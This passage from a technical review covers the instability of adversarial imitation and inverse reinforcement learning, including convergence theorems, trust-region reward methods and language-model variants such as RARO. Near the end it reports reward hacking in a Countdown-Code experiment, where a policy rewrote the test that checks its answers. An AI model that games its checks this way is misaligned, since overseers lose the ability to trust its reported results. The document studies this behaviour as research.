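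Delay also makes cycling worse. In the linear two-action game with simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grew by about 0.5% a round, doubling in 139 rounds. If the reward player uses data from ten rounds earlier, the distance grows by about 3.4% a round and doubles in about 20. With damping of β = 0.5, the distance previously shrank by 2% a round, but with this delay it grows by 1.6%. So a setting that is stable with fresh data can become unstable when someone enlarges the store of old runs in order to run fewer simulations.

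### Small reward changes that flip the policy

Even a discriminator that changes very little between rounds can cause a large change in the best policy. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses this for language models trained by reinforcement learning, but the mathematics applies to any Markov decision process that meets mild continuity conditions. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. If no reward changes by more than δ, no value of Q* changes by more than

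δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.1. The values are therefore continuous in the reward, but the best action can change abruptly. The change in reward cannot reverse the order of the top two actions if their values differ by more than 0.2, but if they are tied, an arbitrarily small change can switch which one the policy chooses.

Imitation systematically produces ties. When the learner matches the expert, GAIL's reward is the same for every action, so all policies tie in a task of fixed length. As the learner gets closer to matching the expert, its best response depends more on small errors in the discriminator.

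Xu proves that entropy regularisation removes these jumps, as in the earlier one-step example, but makes behaviour more random. In a choice between two actions, raising one action's reward by a small δ changes its probability by at most about δ/(4λ). With λ = 0.1, a discriminator error of 0.01 moves the probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. With λ = 0.001, the same error could almost reverse the choice. GAIL's users therefore face a trade-off, because a large λ biases the learner away from the expert and a small λ leaves it sensitive to noise.

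Limiting the size of each policy step also helps. PPO and TRPO keep the policy from changing much in one round, so the discriminator can be updated before the policy moves far. They don't change the direction of the policy's updates, so an error that persists for many rounds can still lead the policy to the wrong action.

### What has been proved

Several theorems show that alternating updates do converge in settings with more structure.

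Cai and colleagues study the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard model for control problems such as returning a drone to a fixed point without using too much power. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, the cost is quadratic in both, and the policy is a matrix K that maps the state to an action. They prove that alternating gradient steps converge to a unique saddle point, with an error that shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. The guarantee holds for the last iterate, even though the problem is not convex in K.

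The theorem holds only under strict conditions. The cost matrices must stay within fixed positive bounds, and the expert must be optimal for some cost inside them. The learner must start with a policy that keeps the system stable, and the step sizes must be small. The cost needs a strongly convex penalty, which makes the saddle point unique but can move it away from the expert's policy. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, which a learner working from sampled runs doesn't have.

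Chen and colleagues allow noisy gradients and much more general environments and policies, including smooth neural policies. They assume that the reward is linear in fixed features, with bounded weights and a quadratic penalty on them, and that the learner's behaviour settles quickly into a steady pattern that doesn't depend on where it started. They prove that at least one round, though not necessarily the last, comes close to a stationary point, where a gradient step would change neither player. A stationary point may still be a poor policy, as with the learner in the two-door corridor that never pushed a door.

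Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, prove that training converges to the best achievable worst-case gap, including the penalty on the reward. Their main results cover finite environments where the policy has a separate probability for each action in each state. The reward can be nonlinear if the penalised objective is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, and the influence of the starting state must again fade quickly. Their algorithm takes many reward steps for each policy step, so the reward player comes close to a best response.

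Their bound applies to the average of the individual policies' worst-case gaps. This is stronger than a guarantee for the mixture, because it means that a policy from a randomly chosen round is good on average when used alone. The bound still doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good. In Syed and Schapire's algorithm, every individual policy could be poor.

After T policy steps, the error is proportional to 1/√T for most of the algorithms studied. For TRPO with an entropy bonus, it is proportional to 1/T, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the bonus changes the objective. With the bonus, halving the error takes about four times as many samples, compared with eight times for TRPO without it and sixteen times for the other methods.

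The repeated reward steps take a lot of computation when the discount factor γ is close to 1. The error from stopping them after K steps shrinks like exp(−(1 − γ)²K), up to constants. With γ = 0.99 and those constants set to one, each tenfold reduction in the error takes about 23,000 more reward steps, and the algorithm repeats them for every policy step. Users of GAIL take only a few reward steps per policy step.

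| | Environment | Reward | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Linear dynamics | Quadratic, with a strongly convex penalty | The last policy and reward |
| Chen and colleagues | General, quickly mixing | Linear in fixed features, with a quadratic penalty | The best round, to a stationary point |
| Guan and colleagues | Finite, quickly mixing | Strongly concave objective | The average round, to the global optimum |

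All three theorems rely on a penalty that gives the reward player a unique best response. Any strongly convex penalty achieves this when the reward is linear, but when the reward is a network, the penalty has to outweigh the network's curvature. A penalty that strong weakens the guarantee, because Guan and colleagues bound the final imitation gap by the optimisation error plus the largest value the penalty can take.

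The theorems conflict, however, on which player should learn faster. Cai and colleagues limit the reward player's step size relative to the policy player's. Chen and colleagues limit the policy player's instead. With the penalty from their experiments, the policy player's steps could be at most 6% as large as the reward player's. Guan and colleagues also let the reward player learn faster. Each condition suits its own proof, so the theorems don't settle which network should learn faster in practice.

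Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a linear reward on three simulated control tasks, with 500 demonstrations each. In one version, they fixed the first two layers of the reward network at random values and trained only the last, which makes the reward linear in the trained weights. In another, they trained all the layers. The fully trained network scored slightly higher, but its training was less stable and took longer. Taking ten reward steps per round instead of one made little difference to the linear version.

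### Searching for a better reward function

Most work on stabilising GAIL changes how the discriminator is trained. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead change how its output becomes a reward. A trained discriminator gives an estimate of the log ratio

ℓ(s, a) = log( d_E(s, a) / d_π(s, a) )

which is positive where the learner does something too rarely and negative where it does it too often. A reward-assignment function turns ℓ into a reward. GAIL's −log D equals log(1 + e^ℓ). Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses ℓ itself, and a variant called FAIRL uses −ℓe^ℓ.

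Chirra and colleagues searched for a new function with a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. They started from four known functions, repeatedly gave the model pairs of them as computer code together with their scores, and asked it to combine their strengths. To score each candidate, they trained a policy with it on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and measured how far the resulting behaviour was from the expert's. The search tried 200 candidates in three hours. The winner was

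r(ℓ) = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

where sigmoid(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). They call the resulting method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL).

| ℓ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 2.13 |
| AIRL | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| FAIRL | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0 | −2.72 | −14.78 |
| DAIL | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Chirra and colleagues found that most of the learner's actions during training had ℓ between −1 and 0, while values near −2 were typical of random behaviour. At −2, GAIL's reward is 18% of its reward for a perfect match, while DAIL's is less than 1%. DAIL's reward also never exceeds 1, so a few extreme estimates can't dominate an update. The researchers think both properties make the signal less noisy. When they tested simpler S-shaped functions with the same range, the ones that gave higher rewards for near-random behaviour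 did worse.

On the game used for the search, DAIL ended 20% closer to the expert's behaviour than GAIL and had a 12.5% higher normalised return. It also beat all the older functions on two other simplified Atari games. On simulated robots, it had the highest mean score but a slightly lower median than AIRL. These comparisons used ten demonstrations per task and 16 random seeds.

The advantage depends on how the discriminator is regularised. Chirra and colleagues compared DAIL and GAIL on the three games under five settings, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

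| Discriminator regularisation | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty (used in the search) | 0.85 | 0.73 |

DAIL won in three of the five. GAIL's score ranges from 0.32 to 0.85, so the choice of regulariser can matter more than the choice of reward function.

Some of the differences between reward functions may also have little to do with stability. The games end when the player loses, and AIRL's rewards were mostly negative, which probably encouraged the learner to lose quickly. DAIL's rewards are always positive, so they favour staying alive, which is useful in these games. Fixing the length of the games would separate this effect from stability, but Chirra and colleagues found that doing so made performance much worse.

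DAIL has no convergence theory. Its reward doesn't correspond to any of the standard divergences between the learner's and the expert's behaviour, and the policy player no longer minimises the quantity the discriminator maximises. The game is therefore not zero-sum, so the regret argument doesn't apply even with exact best responses and averaging.

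## Can the game be replaced by a single optimisation?

The cycles, drifts and delays described so far all come from two players reacting to each other. One objection is that IRL doesn't need two players. If the policy player always finds its exact best response, the reward determines its behaviour, and the only choice left is which reward to use. The problem is then to minimise a single function:

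F(r) = max over π of [ J(π, r) + βH(π) ] − J(π_E, r)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour score a reward by how far the best learner can outdo the expert under it, entropy bonus included. Minimising this score, F, is the same game with the reward player moving first, which doesn't change the game's value.

F is also convex in the reward r. For any fixed policy, the expression is a constant plus a linear function of r, and the maximum of such functions is convex. This holds even without the entropy bonus, but the minimum may then be useless. In the two-action game with β = 0, F is |w| − 0.4w, which has its minimum at a sharp corner where the reward is zero. With β = 1, F is a smooth, bowl-shaped curve.

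| w | 0 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner goes left | 50% | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| F | 0.693 | 0.633 | 0.611 | 0.664 |

For a linear reward, the gradient of F is μ(π) − μ(π_E), where π is the best response to the current weights. Changing the weights also changes π, but this has no first-order effect on F because π is already optimal for the current weights. A gradient descent step on F is therefore the same weight update as in the original loop. If the inner step runs to completion, the single optimisation and the game are the same algorithm, and treating it as a single optimisation only makes it easier to analyse.

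The step size still matters, even though F is convex. In the two-action game, the slope of F changes at a rate of at most 1/β, so every gradient step lowers F if α is below 2β. With α = 0.1 and β below about 0.04, F has a nearly sharp corner at its minimum, and the fixed step size makes the reward keep jumping from one side of the minimum to the other.

### The same function as a likelihood

The numbers in the table are also the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. At w = 0.8, for example, the learner goes left with probability 0.83, so the average is −0.7 ln 0.83 − 0.3 ln 0.17 = 0.66. Minimising F therefore finds the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable.

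To see why this holds over several steps, let V(s) be the reward and entropy bonus that the soft-optimal learner can expect from state s onwards. The soft-optimal policy satisfies

−β log π(a | s) = V(s) − r(s, a) − E[V(s′)]

in a task of fixed length without discounting. Adding this up along a demonstration cancels most of the values and leaves

−β Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t) = J* − Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + luck

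where J* is the best achievable regularised return. The luck term adds up V(s′) − E[V(s′)] over the run, including the random choice of starting state. It is positive when the environment moved the expert to better states than expected.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this decomposition to show when F equals β times the negative log-likelihood. The two are equal with unlimited demonstrations, because the luck averages out. They are also equal for any number of demonstrations if the starting state and the dynamics are deterministic, because then there is no luck. With random dynamics and a finite sample, they differ.

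Suppose an expert can play safe for a reward of 0, or gamble on an even chance of a prize worth θ. In ten demonstrations the expert gambles five times and wins four. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, and half of them were gambles, so with β = 1 it estimates θ = 0. The min-max method minimises F, which matches the expert's average of 0.4 prizes per run. A learner that wins half its gambles must gamble 80% of the time to average that many, which requires θ to be about 2.8. This overestimates how much the expert values the prize, because the expert won more gambles than the odds predict.

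If the expert gambles half the time, the min-max method needs three times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood to be equally accurate in a large sample. But the luck term in the likelihood subtracts one convex function of the reward from another, and the result need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that maximum-likelihood IRL is in general nonconvex under random dynamics, while F stays convex. They leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable in this setting.

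The second equivalence is with behavioural cloning. If the allowed rewards are β log π(a | s) for the policies π in some class, every soft value is zero and the luck disappears. Min-max IRL over those rewards is then exactly maximum-likelihood cloning over those policies, for any sample size. Learning a reward helps with imitation only if the reward class captures something about the expert that is hard to express as a policy.

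The curvature of F also improves the statistical guarantees. In earlier analyses, the error shrinks like 1/√n with n demonstrations. For linear rewards whose weights the data can identify, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert shrinks like 1/n once n is large enough. Reducing it tenfold then takes ten times as many demonstrations, compared with a hundred times as many at the 1/√n rate. The theorem applies to the exact minimiser of F, so it doesn't cover errors from stopping the optimisation early.

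### One policy step per reward step

Computing a best response for every reward is still the expensive part. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, avoid it by taking only one policy step each time they change the reward:

```
repeat K times:
    compute Q, the soft value of each action under
        the current policy and reward
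    π(a | s) ← proportional to exp(Q(s, a))
    sample one demonstration and one run of π
    θ ← θ + α (slope of the demonstration's return
               − slope of the learner's return)
```

Here θ stands for the reward's parameters, the slopes are with respect to θ, and β is 1. The reward update is the usual one, except that the learner's run comes from a policy that hasn't been fully optimised for the current reward.

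Two effects determine how far the policy lags behind. With a fixed reward, each policy step multiplies the error in the soft values by at most γ. Each change in the reward then adds error proportional to the step size α. The lag therefore settles at no more than 1/(1 − γ) times the error added in one round, or 100 times when γ = 0.99. The two-action game has no lag, because a single decision has no later values to go out of date.

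Zeng and colleagues keep the lag small by setting the step size to α = α₀/K^σ, where K is the planned number of rounds and σ is between 0 and 1. The step size stays constant during the run. With σ = 1/2, both the average policy error and the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood shrink like 1/√K, so halving either one takes four times as many rounds. A larger σ reduces the lag but makes the reward change more slowly.

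The result applies to nonlinear rewards with bounded, smooth gradients, in environments where the effect of the starting state fades quickly. For a linear reward the log-likelihood is concave, so any stationary point is a global optimum, but for a nonlinear reward a stationary point may be a poor solution. Like most of the earlier theorems, this one bounds an average over the rounds, not the last policy.

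Zeng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with one expert trajectory per task. On Ant it scored 4,984, compared with 1,154 for GAIL and 5,926 for the expert. They also used a reward learned on one version of Ant to train a new policy on a version with disabled legs. That policy scored 188, compared with 130 for AIRL and 320 for a policy trained on the true reward. IQ-Learn, which also avoids the game by learning only a soft Q function and computing the reward from it, scored −1. A soft Q function depends on the dynamics as well as the reward, so the reward recovered from it may not work when the dynamics change.

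These experiments don't satisfy the theorem's main assumption, that the learner can compute its soft values exactly. Zeng and colleagues replaced that computation with a few updates of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (2025), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues point out that this practical version has no convergence guarantee.

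They prove a result for a version in which two-layer neural networks approximate the reward and the soft values. A single update of the value network per round is enough, but after K rounds the error now shrinks only like K^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. A further error shrinks only as the networks get wider. In the limit of infinite width, the log-likelihood becomes concave in the reward network's parameters, so the stationary point is globally optimal. The experiments used SAC and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so they provide little evidence about whether the theorem's conditions hold in practice.

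### Trust regions for the reward

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) aims for a stronger property, that the likelihood of the expert's behaviour never falls from one round to the next. Its theoretical method, Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO), borrows its idea from TRPO but limits how far the reward, rather than the policy, can move.

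Let ℓ(θ) = −F(r_θ), which with β = 1 and unlimited data is the log-likelihood. Evaluating it at a new reward requires a new best response. TRRO instead keeps the old policy and uses the surrogate

ℓ_old(θ) = J(π_E, r_θ) − J(π_old, r_θ) − H(π_old)

The surrogate has the same value and slope as ℓ at the old reward. Elsewhere it is too optimistic, because π_old is no longer the best response and so makes the expert's lead look larger than it is. Chen and colleagues bound this error in terms of ε, the largest change in the reward of any state and action:

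ℓ(θ) ≥ ℓ_old(θ) − Cε

The right side is a lower bound on ℓ that equals ℓ at the old reward, so ℓ can't fall if TRRO chooses the θ that maximises this bound. They prove that repeating this step, with an exact best response after each reward update, never decreases the likelihood from one round to the next.

The weakness is the size of C. For A actions and rewards between −R and R,

C = 2A/(1 − γ)² + [ (5 − γ)AR + (γ − γ² + 2)A ln A ] / (1 − γ)⁴

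With 4 actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is about 2.7 billion. Changing every reward by at most ε changes each of the surrogate's two returns by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the surrogate rises by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε in this example. The first term of C alone is larger than 2/(1 − γ) for every γ between 0 and 1, so the penalty always outweighs the gain. The bound is therefore highest when the reward doesn't change, and TRRO as written satisfies its theorem by leaving the reward unchanged.

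In the two-action game, starting from w = 0, the surrogate gains 0.4w, but the penalty is about 16.8|w|, so w stays at 0 and the learner keeps going left half the time. The surrogate's actual error is at most w²/2, and using that bound as the penalty would move w to 0.4 in one step, so the learner would go left 69% of the time. A penalty that grows with the square of the change allows small improvements that a proportional penalty can block entirely.

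Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large, which makes the updates too small. They also note that the method needs a wider search if the bound has a local maximum at the old reward, but they treat this as outside the paper's scope.

### Is it the first stability guarantee?

Chen and colleagues call TRRO the first formal guarantee of stability for IRL. That claim is plausible only if stability means that the likelihood never falls between reward updates. Abbeel and Ng, and Syed and Schapire, had already bounded the number of rounds needed to match or beat the expert. Cai and colleagues had also proved that the last policy converges in linear-quadratic problems. This is a stronger result, because a likelihood that never falls may still stay far from the optimum.

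Even on the narrow reading, ordinary gradient steps give the same guarantee under similar assumptions, although Chen and colleagues argue that gradient updates with heuristic step sizes can't ensure an improvement in every round. Zeng and colleagues had shown that the gradient of the log-likelihood changes at a rate bounded by a constant L_c. By a standard result in optimisation, a gradient step with step size below 2/L_c therefore increases the likelihood unless the gradient is zero. This guarantee requires exact gradients and an exact best response, but TRRO also assumes exact policy optimisation. In the two-action game with β = 1, one step of size 0.1 from w = 0 lowers F from 0.693 to 0.678.

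### PIRO in practice

The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable coefficient μ. It measures how much the reward changes on sampled states and actions, as the square root of the summed squared differences. It raises μ when the change is well above a target and lowers μ when the change is well below it. PIRO also trains the policy with several rounds of SAC between reward updates. These changes allow the reward to move, but PIRO no longer has the lower bound or the exact best response that the theorem depends on.

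Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with twelve other methods, averaging five runs per task. They used one expert trajectory for each task except the last, for which they used ten. The table includes Zeng and colleagues' ML-IRL because PIRO reduces to a single-loop method of that kind when μ is zero and each player takes one step.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
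| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,158 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Small ant maze | 35.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Medium ant maze | 26.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Large ant maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 1,063 | −9 | −251 | 254 |

PIRO scored best on eight of the nine tasks. On the five locomotion tasks, ML-IRL also had most of PIRO's advantage over GAIL, and PIRO scored 1% to 18% higher than ML-IRL. In the mazes, ML-IRL failed and PIRO did much better, although PIRO's learning curves still fluctuated. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, about the same as ML-IRL, while GAIL took 3 to 14.

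The gaps between methods may depend heavily on tuning. On Humanoid, a method called f-IRL scored 5,244 in Zeng and colleagues' experiments but 470 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, while GAIL scored 3,016 and 508 respectively. Both papers used the demonstrations released with f-IRL for this task. Chen and colleagues kept each method's original settings but standardised batch sizes and training steps, which may have suited some methods better than others. PIRO was not very sensitive to its target and adjustment factors within the ranges they tried.

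### A discriminator without a game

The methods above update the reward directly. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) keeps a GAIL-style discriminator and changes how the policy uses it.

The log ratio that a discriminator estimates is a useful reward only near the policy that produced the data. Suppose the learner in the two-action game goes left half the time. The log ratio is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for left and ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for right. A learner that fully optimises this reward always goes left, which takes it further from the expert. Its reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of its action probabilities to the expert's, rises from 0.09 to 0.36.

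Arenz and Neumann add a term that remembers which policy trained the discriminator. The learner now maximises the average of

log( d_E(s, a) / d_old(s, a) ) + log π_old(a | s) − log π(a | s)

where d_E and d_old are the visit frequencies of the expert and the old policy. The last two terms penalise moving away from π_old. In the example, the best policy under this objective goes left exactly 70% of the time, so a single full optimisation reaches the expert.

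A problem with several steps may need more rounds, but every improvement on this objective, of any size, reduces the reverse divergence between the learner's visits and the expert's. The usual convergence argument for adversarial training, by contrast, needs small policy steps. Arenz and Neumann conclude that the alternation converges to a stationary point if the discriminator is perfect in every round. This is another guarantee of steady improvement that predates TRRO, but it concerns a different divergence and assumes an exact discriminator instead of an exact policy.

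They also show that AIRL is a special case, despite the word "adversarial" in its name. AIRL builds the current policy's log-probability into its discriminator and separately learns the first two terms of the objective above. When the learner matches the expert, these terms equal log π_E(a | s) instead of a constant. As with the delivery robot, training on them with the entropy bonus reproduces the expert's behaviour but doesn't adapt it to new dynamics.

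AIRL is still unreliable despite the better theory. Zeng and colleagues left it out of their main robot comparison because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments it scored 281 on Humanoid and 73 on Walker. The theory assumes a perfect discriminator, which is a strong assumption when the learner and expert rarely visit the same states.

Arenz and Neumann's algorithm, O-NAIL, learns from demonstrations without acting in the environment. They compared it with ValueDice, a similar method that does solve a game. On Half-Cheetah, O-NAIL worked best with 10,000 policy updates before going back to training the value function, while ValueDice worked best with one. This supports the claim that the new objective tolerates large policy changes. O-NAIL also appeared to get better returns, although Arenz and Neumann warn that the two approaches are so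 similar that practical differences can be hard to demonstrate.

### The unfinished inner loop

Maximum-likelihood IRL replaces the reward player's adversarial steps with the minimisation of a single function, and an exact step of suitable size lowers that function. But the learner still has to find a best response, and a policy with nearly the best return can still behave very differently from the best policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results imply that if a policy's regularised return is ε below the best, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the soft-optimal policy is ε/β.

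In the two-action game with β = 0.1, suppose the reward is already correct and the learner falls short of the optimum by only 0.005. It may still be going left 55% of the time instead of 70%. The next update will then raise the reward for left, even though only the policy needed more training.

If the learner always lags behind its best response, the players can start circling the equilibrium again. Suppose β = 1 and the learner covers only 1% of the distance to its best response in each round. With reward steps of 0.1, players near the equilibrium circle it about once every 220 rounds, and each lap reduces their distance from it to a third of what it was. Reward steps below about 0.003 prevent the circling, but with steps of 0.001 the distance eventually shrinks by only 0.09% a round. With a fully trained learner, the reward could take steps of 0.1 and the distance would shrink by 8% a round,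 but each round would require solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

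## Does the same trouble appear when language models learn from demonstrations?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it fits the earlier framework directly. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the state. The expert data are written answers, sometimes with the reasoning behind them. The reward player is a classifier or critic that scores text, and it is usually a language model too.

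The standard way to use such data is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict the demonstrated tokens. This is behavioural cloning, and it is hard to apply when the experts' reasoning is missing. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) starts from datasets that contain only questions and finished answers. A model that reasons before it answers could reach the same answer through an enormous number of reasoning traces. Computing the likelihood of the answer requires summing over all of them, which is impractical.

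A reward that looks only at the answer avoids the sum. Replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of weight β for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The best policy then gives answer a to question q a probability proportional to

π_ref(a | q) · exp(r(a, q)/β)

Maximising the likelihood of the expert answers under this policy gives the usual outer step. The derivation assumes the best policy for the current reward, but the algorithm uses the policy it has so far, so training is again a game in which the inner loop is not run to completion.

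In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy", and the reward is the probability it assigns to "expert". If half the answers come from each source, the critic's accuracy is (1 + L)/2, where L is the imitation gap under that reward, so 75% accuracy means a gap of 0.5. The payoff is linear in the critic's probabilities, as in the two-action game, so we have strong reason to expect circling.

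### Three designs for the reward player

In RARO, Cai and colleagues' method, one language model plays both the policy and the critic. The critic sees an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 for a correct pick, and the policy earns 1 for a wrong one. On mathematics problems, a tie earns the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6, so the critic should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure of its pick. The two rewards add up to 1.15 after a tie and to 1 otherwise, so the game is not zero-sum and the regret argument doesn't cover it.

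Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt AIRL to demonstrations that include reasoning. Their discriminator scores individual tokens, and the reward is the log-odds of its output. Unlike AIRL, they label a learner's trace as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and their negatives include expert traces with deliberately inserted errors. A trace's label therefore never changes during training, whereas in GAIL the discriminator rates a behaviour as less expert-like as soon as the learner does it too often. The new labels remove much of the pressure that makes training cycle, but they also make the game more like learning to predict correct answers, because comparing final answers does the same job as an answer checker when the demonstrations are correct.

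Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, keep a real checker, or verifier, and multiply its verdict by the discriminator's output:

reward = (1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0) × D

Here D is the estimated probability that the text came from the demonstrations. A wrong answer earns nothing however expert-like it looks.

All three methods train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table compares SFT and reinforcement learning from a verifier with the two methods that work without a verifier. The numbers are percentages of correct answers, except for poetry, where they show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

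| Method and task | Model | SFT | Adversarial | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO, Countdown (make 24 from four numbers) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO, DeepMath | Qwen2.5 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| RARO, poetry | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |
| Fanconi and colleagues, GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| Fanconi and colleagues, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
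| Fanconi and colleagues, MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |

RARO's lead over the best alternative without a verifier is smaller on DeepMath, at 8 points, because a method that rewards the model for assigning high probability to the expert's answer scored 49.3. The rows for Fanconi and colleagues use their most stable setting, which gives one score at the end of each trace. That setting beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, but outside GSM8K its gains were at most 1.7 points, and each score had a margin of error of about 2 points.

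Damani and colleagues aimed instead to keep the accuracy that a verifier brings without its side effects. On bug fixing, with 22,000 human fixes and a 7B model, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed as small as human ones, while training on the verifier alone produced wholesale rewrites. On story writing, where the verifier was another language model's preference, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier alone produced stories that won slightly more often, but over half of them were ominous in tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

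### The instabilities

The clearest case of cycling comes from a version of RARO with one part removed, so that the critic trained only on the policy's latest answers. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing sharply. Cai and colleagues conclude that the policy was cycling through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic had forgotten it. Eventually the critic rated everything a tie, and learning stopped.

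The full method trained steadily on Countdown and DeepMath. On poetry, both players' rewards still oscillated, as did the validation score, though it trended upward. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of this may reflect ambiguity in the task, since many styles of poem can be equally good. The poetry runs also gave the critic only 0.5 for a tie, no more than it would earn on average by flipping a coin. Their sensitivity test on poetry varied a different setting, so it can't show whether the lower tie reward contributed to the oscillation.

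Some of the declines in these experiments don't come from the two-player game. On Countdown, a 3B model trained with RARO improved at first and then got worse, and so did one trained with a verifier and no critic.

Damani and colleagues saw training oscillate when their discriminator read complete stories. The discriminator relied heavily on story length, and the policy's stories swung widely in length. This resembles the two-action game, with "longer" and "shorter" in place of "left" and "right".

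A shorter swing appeared in Countdown-Code, a version of the number puzzle in which the model can also cheat by rewriting the test that checks its answer. The policy started to cheat more often around step 30, but the discriminator then apparently learned to recognise the cheating, and the cheating rate fell back to about 1%. When the policy was trained with the verifier alone, the rate stayed above 96%.

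That 1% is a good result, but it is probably not where the game would settle. A tenth of the demonstrations in this experiment also cheated. Suppose the discriminator could distinguish cheating from honest solutions and nothing else. With cheating in 10% of the demonstrations and 1% of the policy's answers, the optimal discriminator would give

- cheating: D = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91
- honest solutions: D = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 0.48

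so it would reward the policy for cheating more. Training lasted only about 117 steps, and a longer run might bring some of the cheating back.

Fanconi and colleagues found a different problem. When they scored every token instead of only the last, the learned reward could rise while accuracy on held-out questions did not. On GSM8K with the Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 38.4%, far below SFT. They attribute this to the discriminator misjudging individual tokens, which makes the reward noisier. The labels probably contribute, because every token in a trace with a wrong answer counts as a negative example, including the correct steps before the mistake. Scoring every token also does little to help the policy, because the method averages the scores into one number per trace before updating it, which discards the information about which tokens to change.

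The training curves from Fanconi and colleagues also show why a fall in the discriminator's accuracy towards 50% is weak evidence of success. It can happen because the learner has improved or because the discriminator has failed. The researchers could tell which only by checking the learner's answers.

### Which stabilising devices have evidence behind them?

Each system combines several techniques, and the papers tested only some of them separately. The RARO figures below are for a 1.5B model on DeepMath, where the full method scored 41.3% and SFT scored 35.7%.

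| Device | Problem it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training the critic on old outputs too | Cycling through forgotten tricks | RARO: 35.4% without it. Not tested separately in the other two |
| Letting the critic reason first | A critic too weak to tell answers apart | RARO: 35.9% without it |
| Showing the critic both answers | Noisy rewards as the policy improves | RARO: 36.9% without it |
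| Allowing ties | Forced guesses between similar answers | RARO: 38.6% without it |
| One model for both roles | Memory use; possibly poor generalisation | RARO: 39.4% with two models |
| Labels based on the final answer | Rewarding style instead of reasoning | Fanconi and colleagues: 56% with them, 31% without |
| Clipping rewards | Unstable updates from extreme scores | Fanconi and colleagues: no clear effect |
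| Three discriminator steps per policy step | A discriminator that lags behind | Asserted only |
| Pausing the discriminator at 80% accuracy | A discriminator that gets too far ahead | Asserted only |
| Summaries instead of full stories | Superficial cues such as length | Damani and colleagues: steadier training, higher reward |

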